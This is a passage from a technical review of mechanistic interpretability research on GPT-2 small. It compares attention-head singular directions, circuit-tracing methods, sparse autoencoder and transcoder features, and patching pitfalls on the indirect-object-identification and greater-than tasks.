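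Ahmad and colleagues inferred these labels from the words that score high or low, and did not check any of them by changing one direction at a time. The mask shows that a direction was useful in combination with the others, but not what it was useful for. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established each direction's causal role.

They did intervene on a different task, where GPT-2 completes sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They replaced the activations of the directions that write gendered pronouns with their averages from sentences about the other gender. This changed 83.5% of the "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" answers to "he". When they also multiplied the directions' singular values by 5, every answer changed to the other pronoun. These results are good evidence that the directions can control the pronoun,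 but weaker evidence that they normally determine it, particularly for "she".

The same experiment shows that a direction can be mislabelled if it is judged only by the words it promotes. One direction in head 11.7 has a large singular value of 22.07 and mainly promotes "herself", "her" and "she". However, its activation is almost the same in sentences about men and women, and its mask is nearly zero. Calling it a gender direction would wrongly suggest that it helps the model choose a pronoun.

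Wang and colleagues' experiment on the position and name information from the S-inhibition heads is still the best evidence that parts of a head matter separately to indirect object identification. But they did not match the two kinds of information to singular directions.

### Where the perpendicular directions come from

Ahmad and colleagues describe the directions as orthogonal, independent computations. Orthogonality alone is not evidence of independence, because singular value decomposition produces orthogonal directions from any matrix, even a random one. If two singular values are equal, the choice of directions isn't unique, since rotating the pair together gives an equally valid decomposition. Activity along orthogonal directions can also rise and fall together on every sentence.

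The better question is whether training tends to line up the singular directions with the features a head uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a toy model with known features. It stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and they trained an attention head to attend when feature a was in one token and feature b in the other. They proved that in this kind of setting the trained Ω has a single piece, whose two directions are proportional to

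A⁻¹a and B⁻¹b

where the matrices A and B describe how the features in each token are spread out. If the features are spread equally in all directions, the singular directions point exactly along a and b. In the simulations, the features themselves also moved during training, until a and b were perpendicular to the rest. So in the toy model at least, training can produce orthogonality, and the decomposition then recovers it.

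Because nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested indirectly whether singular directions match features. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few of the 64 terms should account for most of a head's preference for one token. On indirect object identification, one to four terms were typically enough in Pythia-160M, and the number was usually small in GPT-2 as well. When they randomly rotated the directions in Pythia while keeping the singular values, this pattern disappeared.

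The rotation test is strong evidence that the singular directions reflect something in the trained model and are not just a convenient set of axes, but it does not show that each direction is one feature. Real features are not spread equally, and a head may use more than 64 of them, in which case some must share a direction. A feature could also occupy several directions.

### Tracing the directions that make a head attend

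Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start with one head attending to one word and work backwards to the heads that caused that attention, whereas a mask describes a whole dataset.

1. Choose a head that puts more than half its attention on one position.
2. Calculate the 64 terms of the attention score. Discard as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and keep the rest as the signal.
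3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the signal's directions, both at the position where the chosen head is working and at the position it attends to.
4. Keep the smallest group of earlier heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total.
5. Repeat the process for every head in that group that itself attends mainly to one position.

Suppose the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, and including the 6 would make the sum positive, so the signal is the 9 and the 6. In GPT-2, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. The method needs only one run of the model per sentence and no altered sentences for comparison.

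Franco and Crovella traced 256 sentences back from the three name movers. The number of directions a head used depended on its job. Previous token head 4.11 mostly used one, so we can explain where it attends with that direction instead of the whole head. S-inhibition head 8.6 regularly used about six, and name mover 9.9 used more. Duplicate token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens to tell whether they are identical. Dividing head 3.0 into dozens of nodes would not explain anything more, since the directions all serve that one comparison.

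After the researchers filtered the trace to its most frequent edges, it contained 69% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. The extra heads include 2.8, which attends to the verb "gave" and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Some of the extra heads may be false positives. Franco and Crovella suspect their rule for noise is too permissive, and the trace leaves out the MLP layers.

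They tested individual edges by removing or doubling the signal that one head sent to another. Almost every removal lowered the logit difference, and doubling the signal raised it. These interventions changed the residual stream very little and left its direction almost unaltered. The labels in heads 9.6 and 9.9 have not been tested with this kind of intervention. However, removing a signal removes all its directions together, so it cannot show that each of them matters.

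### Families of circuits for single prompts

Franco and colleagues traced their circuits for single sentences with ACC++, a successor to this method (ACC stands for attention-causal communication). ACC++ treats each combination of one earlier component and one singular direction as a candidate. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, which makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the others. It then removes the strongest candidates until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become the edges of the circuit. On this task in GPT-2, the average graph had 85 nodes and 154 edges, down from 205 nodes and 639 edges under an earlier version of the method.

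The nodes are still heads and MLP layers at particular positions. The directions are on the edges and specify what one component sends to another. This seems a sensible compromise because it keeps the graph readable while distinguishing the messages a single head receives.

To find the families, Franco and colleagues listed every edge in each sentence's circuit with its direction, and grouped sentences whose lists overlapped. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, with no further grouping by wording, while Pythia's formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

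In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads in the representative circuit mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the answer is the first name, this signal doesn't help, and the circuit uses vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure. Head 9.9 copies the right name in both cases, so a graph of whole heads would not show this difference.

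The finding fits Wang and colleagues' estimate that position matters more than the name itself, but the wording of the labels deserves caution because a language model wrote them after seeing the text where each signal was strongest. In a second check, the labels fitted those passages significantly better than random ones for 63% of GPT-2's signals and 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model. Many labels are therefore better than chance but not precise. The grouping of circuits does not depend on the labels.

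Franco and colleagues found the same contrast between components and signals across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the languages shared some signals, while other signals were specific to a language.

### Affinity between heads

The weights also show which heads are able to communicate, before the model reads any text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that a later head reads from. Their measure is

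PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. If the two subspaces share ten perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the measure is 10. For two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2's residual stream, the measure would be about 5.3.

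The composition score, an older measure by Elhage and colleagues, gives more weight to directions with large singular values. The projection kernel ignores singular values and recovers the known circuit more clearly. Its highest scores include the links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and of backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. Ignoring singular values may help because Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found that some of the largest contributions to attention come from directions with small singular values.

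A high score means only that the second head could read much of what the first one writes. Head 4.7, for example, scores highly with many later heads, but that does not make it part of this task's circuit. The projection kernel also treats each head's subspace as a whole, so it does not show which of the shared directions carry the position of the repeated name.

### Can patching a direction mislead?

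*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a direction can change a model's answer as predicted even when the model does not use that direction. This can happen because the patch may work through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only that part of an activation. If h is the original activation and h′ the one from another input, the result is

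h + (h′·v − h·v)v

The example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is x. Only the third unit contributes to the output, since the first is disconnected from it and the second is dormant (always zero).

When x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x was 5, patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs and the second affects the output, although neither normally carries the signal from input to output.

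To look for the same thing in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent. They trained it to find directions that, when patched, make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. One was in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. An MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity don't affect anything later. If a learned direction is genuine, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make little difference to the effect of patching.

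| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop above 100% means that, on average, the model now scores the wrong name higher than the right one. The direction in the residual stream passed the test. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect, and patching the whole layer had slightly improved the model's performance.

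Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that natural differences between inputs usually include some variation that doesn't affect later layers, so a genuine direction may also have a disconnected part. In the toy network, the direction of the third unit carries the signal, but when they remove its disconnected part, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore wrongly reject that direction.

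Their general point is sound, but this calculation does not establish it. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the direction, which shortens it, and then patch with the shortened direction. Patching as defined above requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because the network has only one output and so only one connected direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

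Wu and colleagues' second objection is to the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that a large drop in the logit difference can leave every answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so shifting the logit difference by half is substantial for one of them. This argument is reasonable, and Wu and colleagues' own results suggest that the heads of layer 8 share information about name position, since no direction within a single head flipped any answers. Comparing the direction's effect with that of the whole MLP layer is more informative. *Whose Effect Is It? (2026)* makes that comparison central, and takes the gap as a sign that the network doesn't produce the direction's effect itself. It adds that such an edit may be no larger than a natural difference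 between two inputs, so checking its size will not expose the problem.

Another possible explanation for a gap of this kind is that the layer contains two useful signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues note that the two explanations are mathematically equivalent. In the toy network, the directions (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) and (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) both carry x and have opposite effects on the output. But they carry the same amount on every input, so the network never uses one without the other. Makelov and colleagues consider real cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, because their argument predicts such a pair in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate.

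This objection applies less to singular directions than to directions found by training on the output. A direction with a singular value above zero is connected to its own head by construction, and Franco and Crovella's tests change only signals that a head actually sent. The objection applies more to Ahmad and colleagues' masks, because they are trained to match the output while mixing activations from two sentences. The mixture may contain combinations that neither sentence produces. Their pronoun experiment takes the model further from normal operation by multiplying singular values by 5 or more.

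## Indirect object identification with dictionary features as nodes

Sparse dictionaries offer another way to divide a head's activity, into directions that researchers learn from the model's activations on text and not from the weights alone. In 2024 three teams applied such dictionaries to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where they could check the features against Wang and colleagues' circuit. The S-inhibition heads in that circuit pass on the position of the repeated name, but nobody had established what "position" means here. It could be how far into the text the name occurs, how far back its first occurrence is, or which of the two names came first.

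### The word "and"

One team trained an SAE for each attention layer on the combined output of its heads. Before interpreting any features, they replaced each layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction to check whether it preserved the information needed for the task. In layers 1 to 6, the logit difference stayed close to normal. In layers 0, 7 and 8, it fell noticeably. In the later layers it rose, but the KL divergence from the normal model was high, so the reconstructions were probably damaging the model there too. These poor reconstructions ruled out a complete circuit of features, because the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers come after them. The team suspected that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that individual names are too rare in ordinary text for an SAE to learn those features well.

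The induction heads, in layers 5 and 6, fell within the usable range. At the second "John", hundreds of layer 5 features were active on at least one of 100 sentences. When the team removed these features one at a time, only three removals lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Removing the error term had little effect. All three features respond to repeated names and get most of their activation from induction head 5.5. Two are active when the name first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third when it first appeared after "and", as in "Mary and John". Head 5.5 seems to do ordinary induction in both cases, so its attention pattern would not have revealed the difference.

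The features suggested that the position signal encodes only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The team tested this without the SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a sentence that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This sentence kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained about 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0%. When the only change to the sentence was replacing "and" with "alongside", the model retained 43%. Five other substitutes for "and" had similar effects.

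Replacing "and" with "alongside" doesn't change the order of the names, so the result counts against the explanation that the heads record which name came first. But it doesn't show that "and" is the whole signal, since 43% is a lot to retain. Some of that 43% may come from the separate signal about the name itself, because the sentence with "alongside" kept the original names. "Alongside" may also be similar enough to "and" to activate the same features weakly.

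The features also change the account of the S-inhibition heads. The team followed one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. They split the attention score for the second of the two names into contributions from pairs of features, one from layer 5 and one describing the name. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 sentences, and all the pairs that included an error term together explained about 15%.

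| Start of the sentence | Layer 5 features at the second "John" | Effect on head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John" | Repeated name that came after "and" | Attends less to the name after "and", which is "John" |
| "When John and Mary" | Repeated name that came before "and" | Attends more to the name after "and", which is "Mary" |

"S-inhibition" describes this path well only when the answer comes first. When the answer comes second, the same heads work partly by directing attention to it. This fits the families of circuits that Franco and colleagues later found by tracing single sentences.

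### A graph that is linear once attention is fixed

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found features for "and" independently, while trying to trace the whole route from the input to the answer. The difficulty with such a graph is that a transformer isn't linear. The effect of one feature on a later one usually depends on what else is active, so researchers have to approximate it. Ge and colleagues avoided this by replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder and holding the attention weights at the values the model had computed for that sentence. The activation of a feature u is then

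aᵤ = max(0, k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + … + kₙaₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of earlier features and each k is the strength of a connection. If u is active, the sum is positive and aᵤ is just the sum. The direct connection from an earlier feature to a transcoder feature also has the same strength on every input. A connection through the original MLP layer has no such fixed strength.

A feature's attribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which measures how much of the output passes through it. The standard way to prune a graph is to compute every attribution once and then remove the features that fall below a threshold. Ge and colleagues' alternative, hierarchical attribution, removes features during the backward pass:

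1. Start at the output and move backwards through the graph.
2. Compute each feature's attribution using only the paths that run through features still in the graph.
3. If the attribution is below the threshold, remove the feature immediately, so that nothing earlier gets credit for acting through it.
4. Continue until the pass reaches the input tokens.

Suppose feature B adds 0.4 to the output, the sum of 3 from feature C and −2.6 from feature D. With a threshold of 0.5, both methods remove B. The standard method keeps C because its attribution is 3, even if C affects the output only through B. Hierarchical attribution removes C as well. On 20 sentences from this task, hierarchical attribution consistently preserved more of the logit than the standard method with a circuit of the same size.

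Linearity also makes a circuit easy to score. Ge and colleagues proved that the attributions of the graph's starting points add up exactly to the output. Researchers can therefore calculate how much of the output a pruned circuit accounts for. They don't have to ablate anything to do this, so they avoid the problem of backup heads.

This exactness depends on including the error terms among the starting points, but Ge and colleagues discard them, and their dictionaries explain only 69% to 94% of the variance in the attention and MLP outputs. A positive threshold also removes every feature that lowers the output, so the method cannot find a counterpart to the negative name movers. Most importantly for this task, fixing the attention weights does not explain how the name movers come to attend to the right name, which is the central step. To explain it, Ge and colleagues must return to the important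 heads, split their attention scores into pairs of features, and trace those features back.

They did this for two sentences that differ only in the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the explanation runs as follows:

1. At "Mary", a "consecutive entity" feature combines the name with the fact that the previous word was "and".
2. The second "John" activates an induction feature that promotes "and", the word that followed "John" the first time.
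3. At the final "to", an "association" feature uses this information to make the name movers attend to the entity that came after "and".

Step 2 suggests an answer to Wang and colleagues' open question about how induction heads supply the position of a name. In these sentences, a name that was followed by "and" must be the first of the pair, so the prediction of "and" can serve as the position signal even though "and" is not the next word.

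When Mary is named first, the model cannot use the same route. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at "Mary" can depend on the "and" that follows. "Mary" activates a "center entity" feature, which marks a person or object likely to be the main topic, and the model retrieves this feature at the final "to". On this route, unlike the first, another central character mentioned earlier could compete with Mary, because the feature carries no information about "and".

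Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits might not generalize beyond the inputs they studied, and call their account of the roles non-rigorous. The experiment with "alongside" is stronger evidence that "and" matters across sentences, while Ge and colleagues offer a plausible account of how it matters.

### Grading SAEs against known attributes

An SAE can produce readable features and still miss something the model uses. To detect this, researchers need an independent list of what the activations contain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took such a list from the head circuit. They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S), and the order of the two names. They then approximated the activation a of each head in the circuit as

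a ≈ ā + u(IO) + u(S) + u(order)

where ā is the average activation over all sentences. The vector u(IO = Mary) is the average activation over sentences whose answer is "Mary", minus ā. If one coordinate averages 2 over all sentences and 5 over those with the answer "Mary", the vector for "Mary" has a 3 in that coordinate. The researchers calculated these vectors from 20,000 sentences, separately for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads. Since they chose the features themselves, they call the result a supervised dictionary. They graded SAEs against it in three ways.

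In the test of approximation, replacing the activations of a class of heads with the dictionary's reconstruction should preserve the logit difference, and replacing them with only the average and the error term should destroy it. The supervised dictionary did well on both. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came fairly close, while SAEs trained on general web text did much worse.

The test of control checks whether swapping features changes one attribute and nothing else. For example, to change the answer from "Mary" to "Mike", the supervised edit subtracts u(IO = Mary) and adds u(IO = Mike). Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared the model's prediction after such edits with its prediction after patching in activations from a sentence that contained "Mike". The two predictions matched more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit. For the SAEs, an algorithm chose which few features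 to remove and add to get closest to the target activation.

They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because otherwise a useless dictionary could score perfectly. A dictionary with one feature for each of the about 93,000 combinations of two names and an order could make any edit by swapping one feature, without separating the attributes.

In the first experiments, SAEs trained on the task could change the order and, to a small extent, the answer, but they needed more swaps than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more features to have a clear effect. Makelov and colleagues found that these did no better than SAEs trained on the task with feature directions frozen at random values.

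In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reported better results with newer SAE designs. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the k most active features on each input, and gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, were competitive with the supervised dictionary. The top-k SAEs did this with three active features, one swap and no information about the attributes. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to training. However, these SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences. Feature circuits for other behaviours, such as grammar, often use dictionaries trained on general text, and standard SAEs trained on general text still controlled this task poorly.

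The test of interpretability looks for a property of the sentence, such as "the answer is Mary", that matches when a feature is active. It scores the match by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the feature's active sentences that have the property, and R is the share of sentences with the property on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80 sentences, 60 of which are among the 100 with the answer "Mary", has a P of 0.75, an R of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.67. Many SAE features scored above 0.8 for some property. For SAEs trained on the task, keeping only the features that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

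### A missing attribute and a scattered one

Makelov and colleagues found two faults in the SAEs by examining the queries of name mover 10.0, which contain all three attributes. Removing either the answer's name or the subject's name from these queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both affect the model's output. At best, though, the SAEs had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for about 85% of the names as answers and only about 10% of the names as subjects. The researchers call one of these faults, the failure to learn features for an attribute that matters, occlusion. They varied the dictionary size from 1,024 to 8,192 features and the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100, and trained on more sentences than there are combinations of attributes, but the SAEs still lacked such features for most subjects.

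The likely cause is that the vectors for answers in these queries are slightly longer than the vectors for subjects, so an SAE limited to a few active features reduces its error more by representing the answers. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the answer vectors from the activations, the SAEs learned features for more subjects and fewer answers. Random vectors with the same difference in length produced a similar pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers accepted features with lower F1 scores. Some of the missing subjects may therefore be represented by features that respond to several things. Still, a researcher who looked only at the clean features would wrongly conclude that head 10.0 hardly uses the subject's name.

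The order of the names has the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences with the same order, and these groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Randomness in training does not fully explain it, because SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different sentences learned similar features more often than chance would predict.

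A simulation suggests that the training objective itself encourages over-splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, for which the ideal dictionary would seem to have two features, one pointing at the center of each cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 features with randomly drawn directions achieved a lower loss than this two-feature dictionary at every sparsity penalty they compared, and more data would not remove this advantage.

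Over-splitting gives a graph too many nodes, which can be fixed by merging the fragments into one node for name order, unless they affect attention differently. Makelov and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. Occlusion is harder to fix because there is no node to merge or split. They noticed it only because they knew from Wang and colleagues' work on attention heads to look for the subject's name.

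### "The keys": a feature that tracks failure

Features might seem well suited to finding which property of the object affects GPT-2's choice of name, a question that work on attention heads left open. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2's failures from its successes. They tested the model on 300 sentences, of which it got 79.7% right, and averaged the activations of 24,576 features at the input to layer 8 over the last three tokens.

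The feature most strongly associated with failure was number 17,491, whose automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. This difference arose from the object in the sentence, because the feature was active on the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys" and almost inactive on the rest. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the others.

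Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether GPT-2 confuses door keys with encryption keys and whether this disrupts its choice of name. When they removed the feature at every token position, accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The feature may only register the word "keys" while something else causes the failures. The cause could also be spread over several features or lie in an earlier layer.

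Two further checks weaken the case for this feature. A simple classifier trained to predict failure was scored by the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success. It scored 0.839 using feature 17,491 alone, 0.927 using the 100 most strongly associated features, and 0.929 using the raw residual stream, so the SAE added labels but did not improve prediction. In repeats of the analysis on five random samples of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" was always between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one sample.

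The effect of "the keys" is therefore real, but no single feature explains it. The effect also doesn't show that GPT-2 mixes up the two people. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the first word the model produced was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the two names. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail the newer test even if it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. Outside the sentences about keys, only five features differed significantly between failures and successes, compared with 146 in the full set.

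### What the features added to the heads

Much of what the dictionary features show was already in the head circuit. Seven of the ten heads that Ge and colleagues name in their feature circuits also appear in Wang and colleagues' table, with matching roles. Makelov and colleagues found features for the subject in the duplicate token heads, features for order in the induction and S-inhibition heads, and features for the answer in the outputs of the name movers. This agreement is a reason to trust both methods more, but it doesn't explain anything further about the task.

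The name movers show that a finer graph can be a worse description. In the output of head 9.9, one feature responds to 23 names, many of which begin with E, and another responds only to "Ashley". Wang and colleagues had already shown that this head copies almost any name it attends to. That rule predicts what the head will write for all these names, including those without a clean SAE feature. Similarly, the two layer 5 features for a name that came before "and" should count as one node until someone finds a difference in what they do.

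Dictionary features helped most where one head sends different information on different sentences. Head 5.5 indicates which side of "and" the repeated name was on, and head 8.6 can direct attention towards the answer as well as away from the subject. A graph of whole heads has the same nodes and edges whichever information a head sends. After using the features to decide what to look for, researchers could confirm the role of "and" by changing a word and patching whole layers, so the finding does not depend on the quality of the dictionary.

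The supervised dictionary also revealed a difference between heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class. Makelov and colleagues split the attention scores of the three name movers into contributions from pairs of attributes. In head 10.0, but not in 9.6 or 9.9, the answer's name in the query reduces attention to that name. The information comes from heads 9.6 and 9.9, which have already written the answer to the residual stream. If they have written "Mary", head 10.0 therefore attends less to "Mary", much as the backup heads do, and relies on the order of the two names to distinguish between them.

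## The greater-than task: neurons and cross-layer features compared

The greater-than task is a better test of neurons, and of the features that replace them, than indirect object identification because it depends more on the MLP layers, whereas indirect object identification depends mainly on attention. The model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should complete the second year with a number above 11. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, then examined the neurons of one MLP layer.

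### Heads that carry the year, layers that compare

Hanna and colleagues generated sentences with 120 different nouns and start years from seven centuries. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year, their main measure is

probability difference = P(years after YY) − P(years up to and including YY)

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without reading the start year. A second measure therefore subtracts the probability of the year just before YY from that of the year just after it, and GPT-2 averaged 6 percentage points on this measure.

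They found the circuit by path patching, using a second version of each sentence with a start year ending in 01. On this version, a node that normally promotes years after 1741 promotes years after 1701, many of which are wrong for the original sentence. The nodes that mattered most were seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend from the final token to the start year and copy it to the final position, where the MLP layers do the comparison.

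| MLP layer | Direct effect on the end year | Performance lost by patching the direct path | Performance lost by patching paths through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Changes mainly the start year's own score | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Promotes years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Promotes years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Promotes roughly the first 50 years after it | Not reported | None, as it is the last layer |

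When everything outside the circuit received the 01 version, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. In the reverse experiment it was −36.6%, so the model mostly chose years that were too early.

The circuit also works on sentences that don't involve wars or dates. It recovered 88.9% of GPT-2's performance on sentences about price ranges, and *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compares 12 tasks, finds that the year and price tasks use largely the same components. But GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it produces wrong answers. After "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be earlier than 17YY, but the model still predicts later years.

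Other models may do the task with different heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose five heads in each of three larger models because they had the attention pattern the task seems to require. Removing them lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but by 1 in OLMo 1B and 5 in OLMoE.

### What a single neuron can do

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 to the logits, and most made almost no difference. For the important ones they drew heatmaps, with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year. Each cell shows how much the neuron raises or lowers that end year:

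effect on end year ZZ = a(YY) × g(ZZ)

Here a(YY) is the neuron's activation when the start year is YY, and g(ZZ) is a fixed number set by the weights. The start year can therefore only rescale a neuron's whole row. A single neuron cannot promote all years above 11 in one sentence and only those above 50 in another, so no neuron computes greater-than by itself.

The summed heatmaps of the ten most important neurons show that together they roughly promote years after the start year, YY, and suppress earlier ones. The top 100 or 200 neurons give a sharper boundary. The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct effect for the others. The tenth suppresses all end years when the start year is in roughly the last ten of the century. The layer is therefore a good node for locating the comparison, and examining its neurons shows how the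 layer can perform it.

### Goodfire's replication

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with learned features. It used a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features, about 79 of which are active at a time. The transcoder's token accuracy is 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which GPT-2 makes the same top prediction when the features replace its MLP layers. The features alone are a rough substitute for the model, but the analysis of the task added the error terms back.

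Goodfire's researchers built an attribution graph for just the sentence about 1711. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features that influenced it most. They then ran about 100 sentences with different start years and drew the same kind of heatmap for each feature, adding up everything it writes to later layers. They picked the features in the table by hand because they were clear or interesting, so the features aren't a representative sample.

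| Feature | Start years for which it acts | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 407684 | Nearly all | Above about 15 |
| 451291 | Many, with gaps | Mainly above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years |

Feature 425104 promotes large years whatever the start year, so it raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. Feature 461858 instead acts only for a narrow range of start years and promotes suitable answers for them. The researchers contrast both kinds of feature with the neurons, which respond to the start year across wider ranges.

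The contrast between neurons and features is smaller than it looks. A feature's heatmap, like a neuron's, is one activation multiplied by a fixed set of effects, so a single feature cannot compute greater-than either. Some neurons also behave much like feature 425104. For example, Hanna and colleagues report that the fourth most important neuron promotes later years for every start year.

Feature 402486 may help GPT-2 predict the length of the war rather than compare years, which would explain why it favours small numbers in a greater-than task. When the start year is 11, promoting low years favours a short war, and GPT-2's probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start.

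For some features, the heatmaps also don't match the text that activates them most. In ordinary text, feature 425104 is most active around the larger years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals, which suggests it does depend on context. Feature 349410 acts only for start year 11 in the heatmap, but elsewhere it is active before many numbers under 30. Goodfire offers no firm explanation for this.

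### Features for odd and even years

The replication also found that when the start year is odd, feature 399423 promotes even end years and suppresses odd ones, an effect the neuron study had not reported. Of 146 features, it had the sixth-largest influence on the answer "20". In other text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire's researchers interpret it as a general feature for opposites, including odd and even. Another feature promotes multiples of 5, and a third promotes end years ending in 2, mostly when the start year ends in 1.

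Whether a year is even has nothing to do with whether it comes after 1711. In a joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen, Hanna and colleagues call the parity feature "a seemingly inappropriate heuristic" for the task. A language model may still use such a heuristic, because it is trained to predict text, not to do arithmetic. However, a large attribution score does not establish a feature's effect the way an ablation would. One simple check, which needs no feature dictionary, is whether GPT-2 gives even end years more probability after odd start years than after even ones. If it does, removing feature 399423 should shrink the difference.

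### Three explanations for the mismatch

The first possibility is that Goodfire's researchers selected different kinds of units. They chose features using a sentence with a start year of 11, where almost any feature that promotes large numbers helps. A feature specialized for 1760 would be inactive on that sentence, so it could not appear in the graph.

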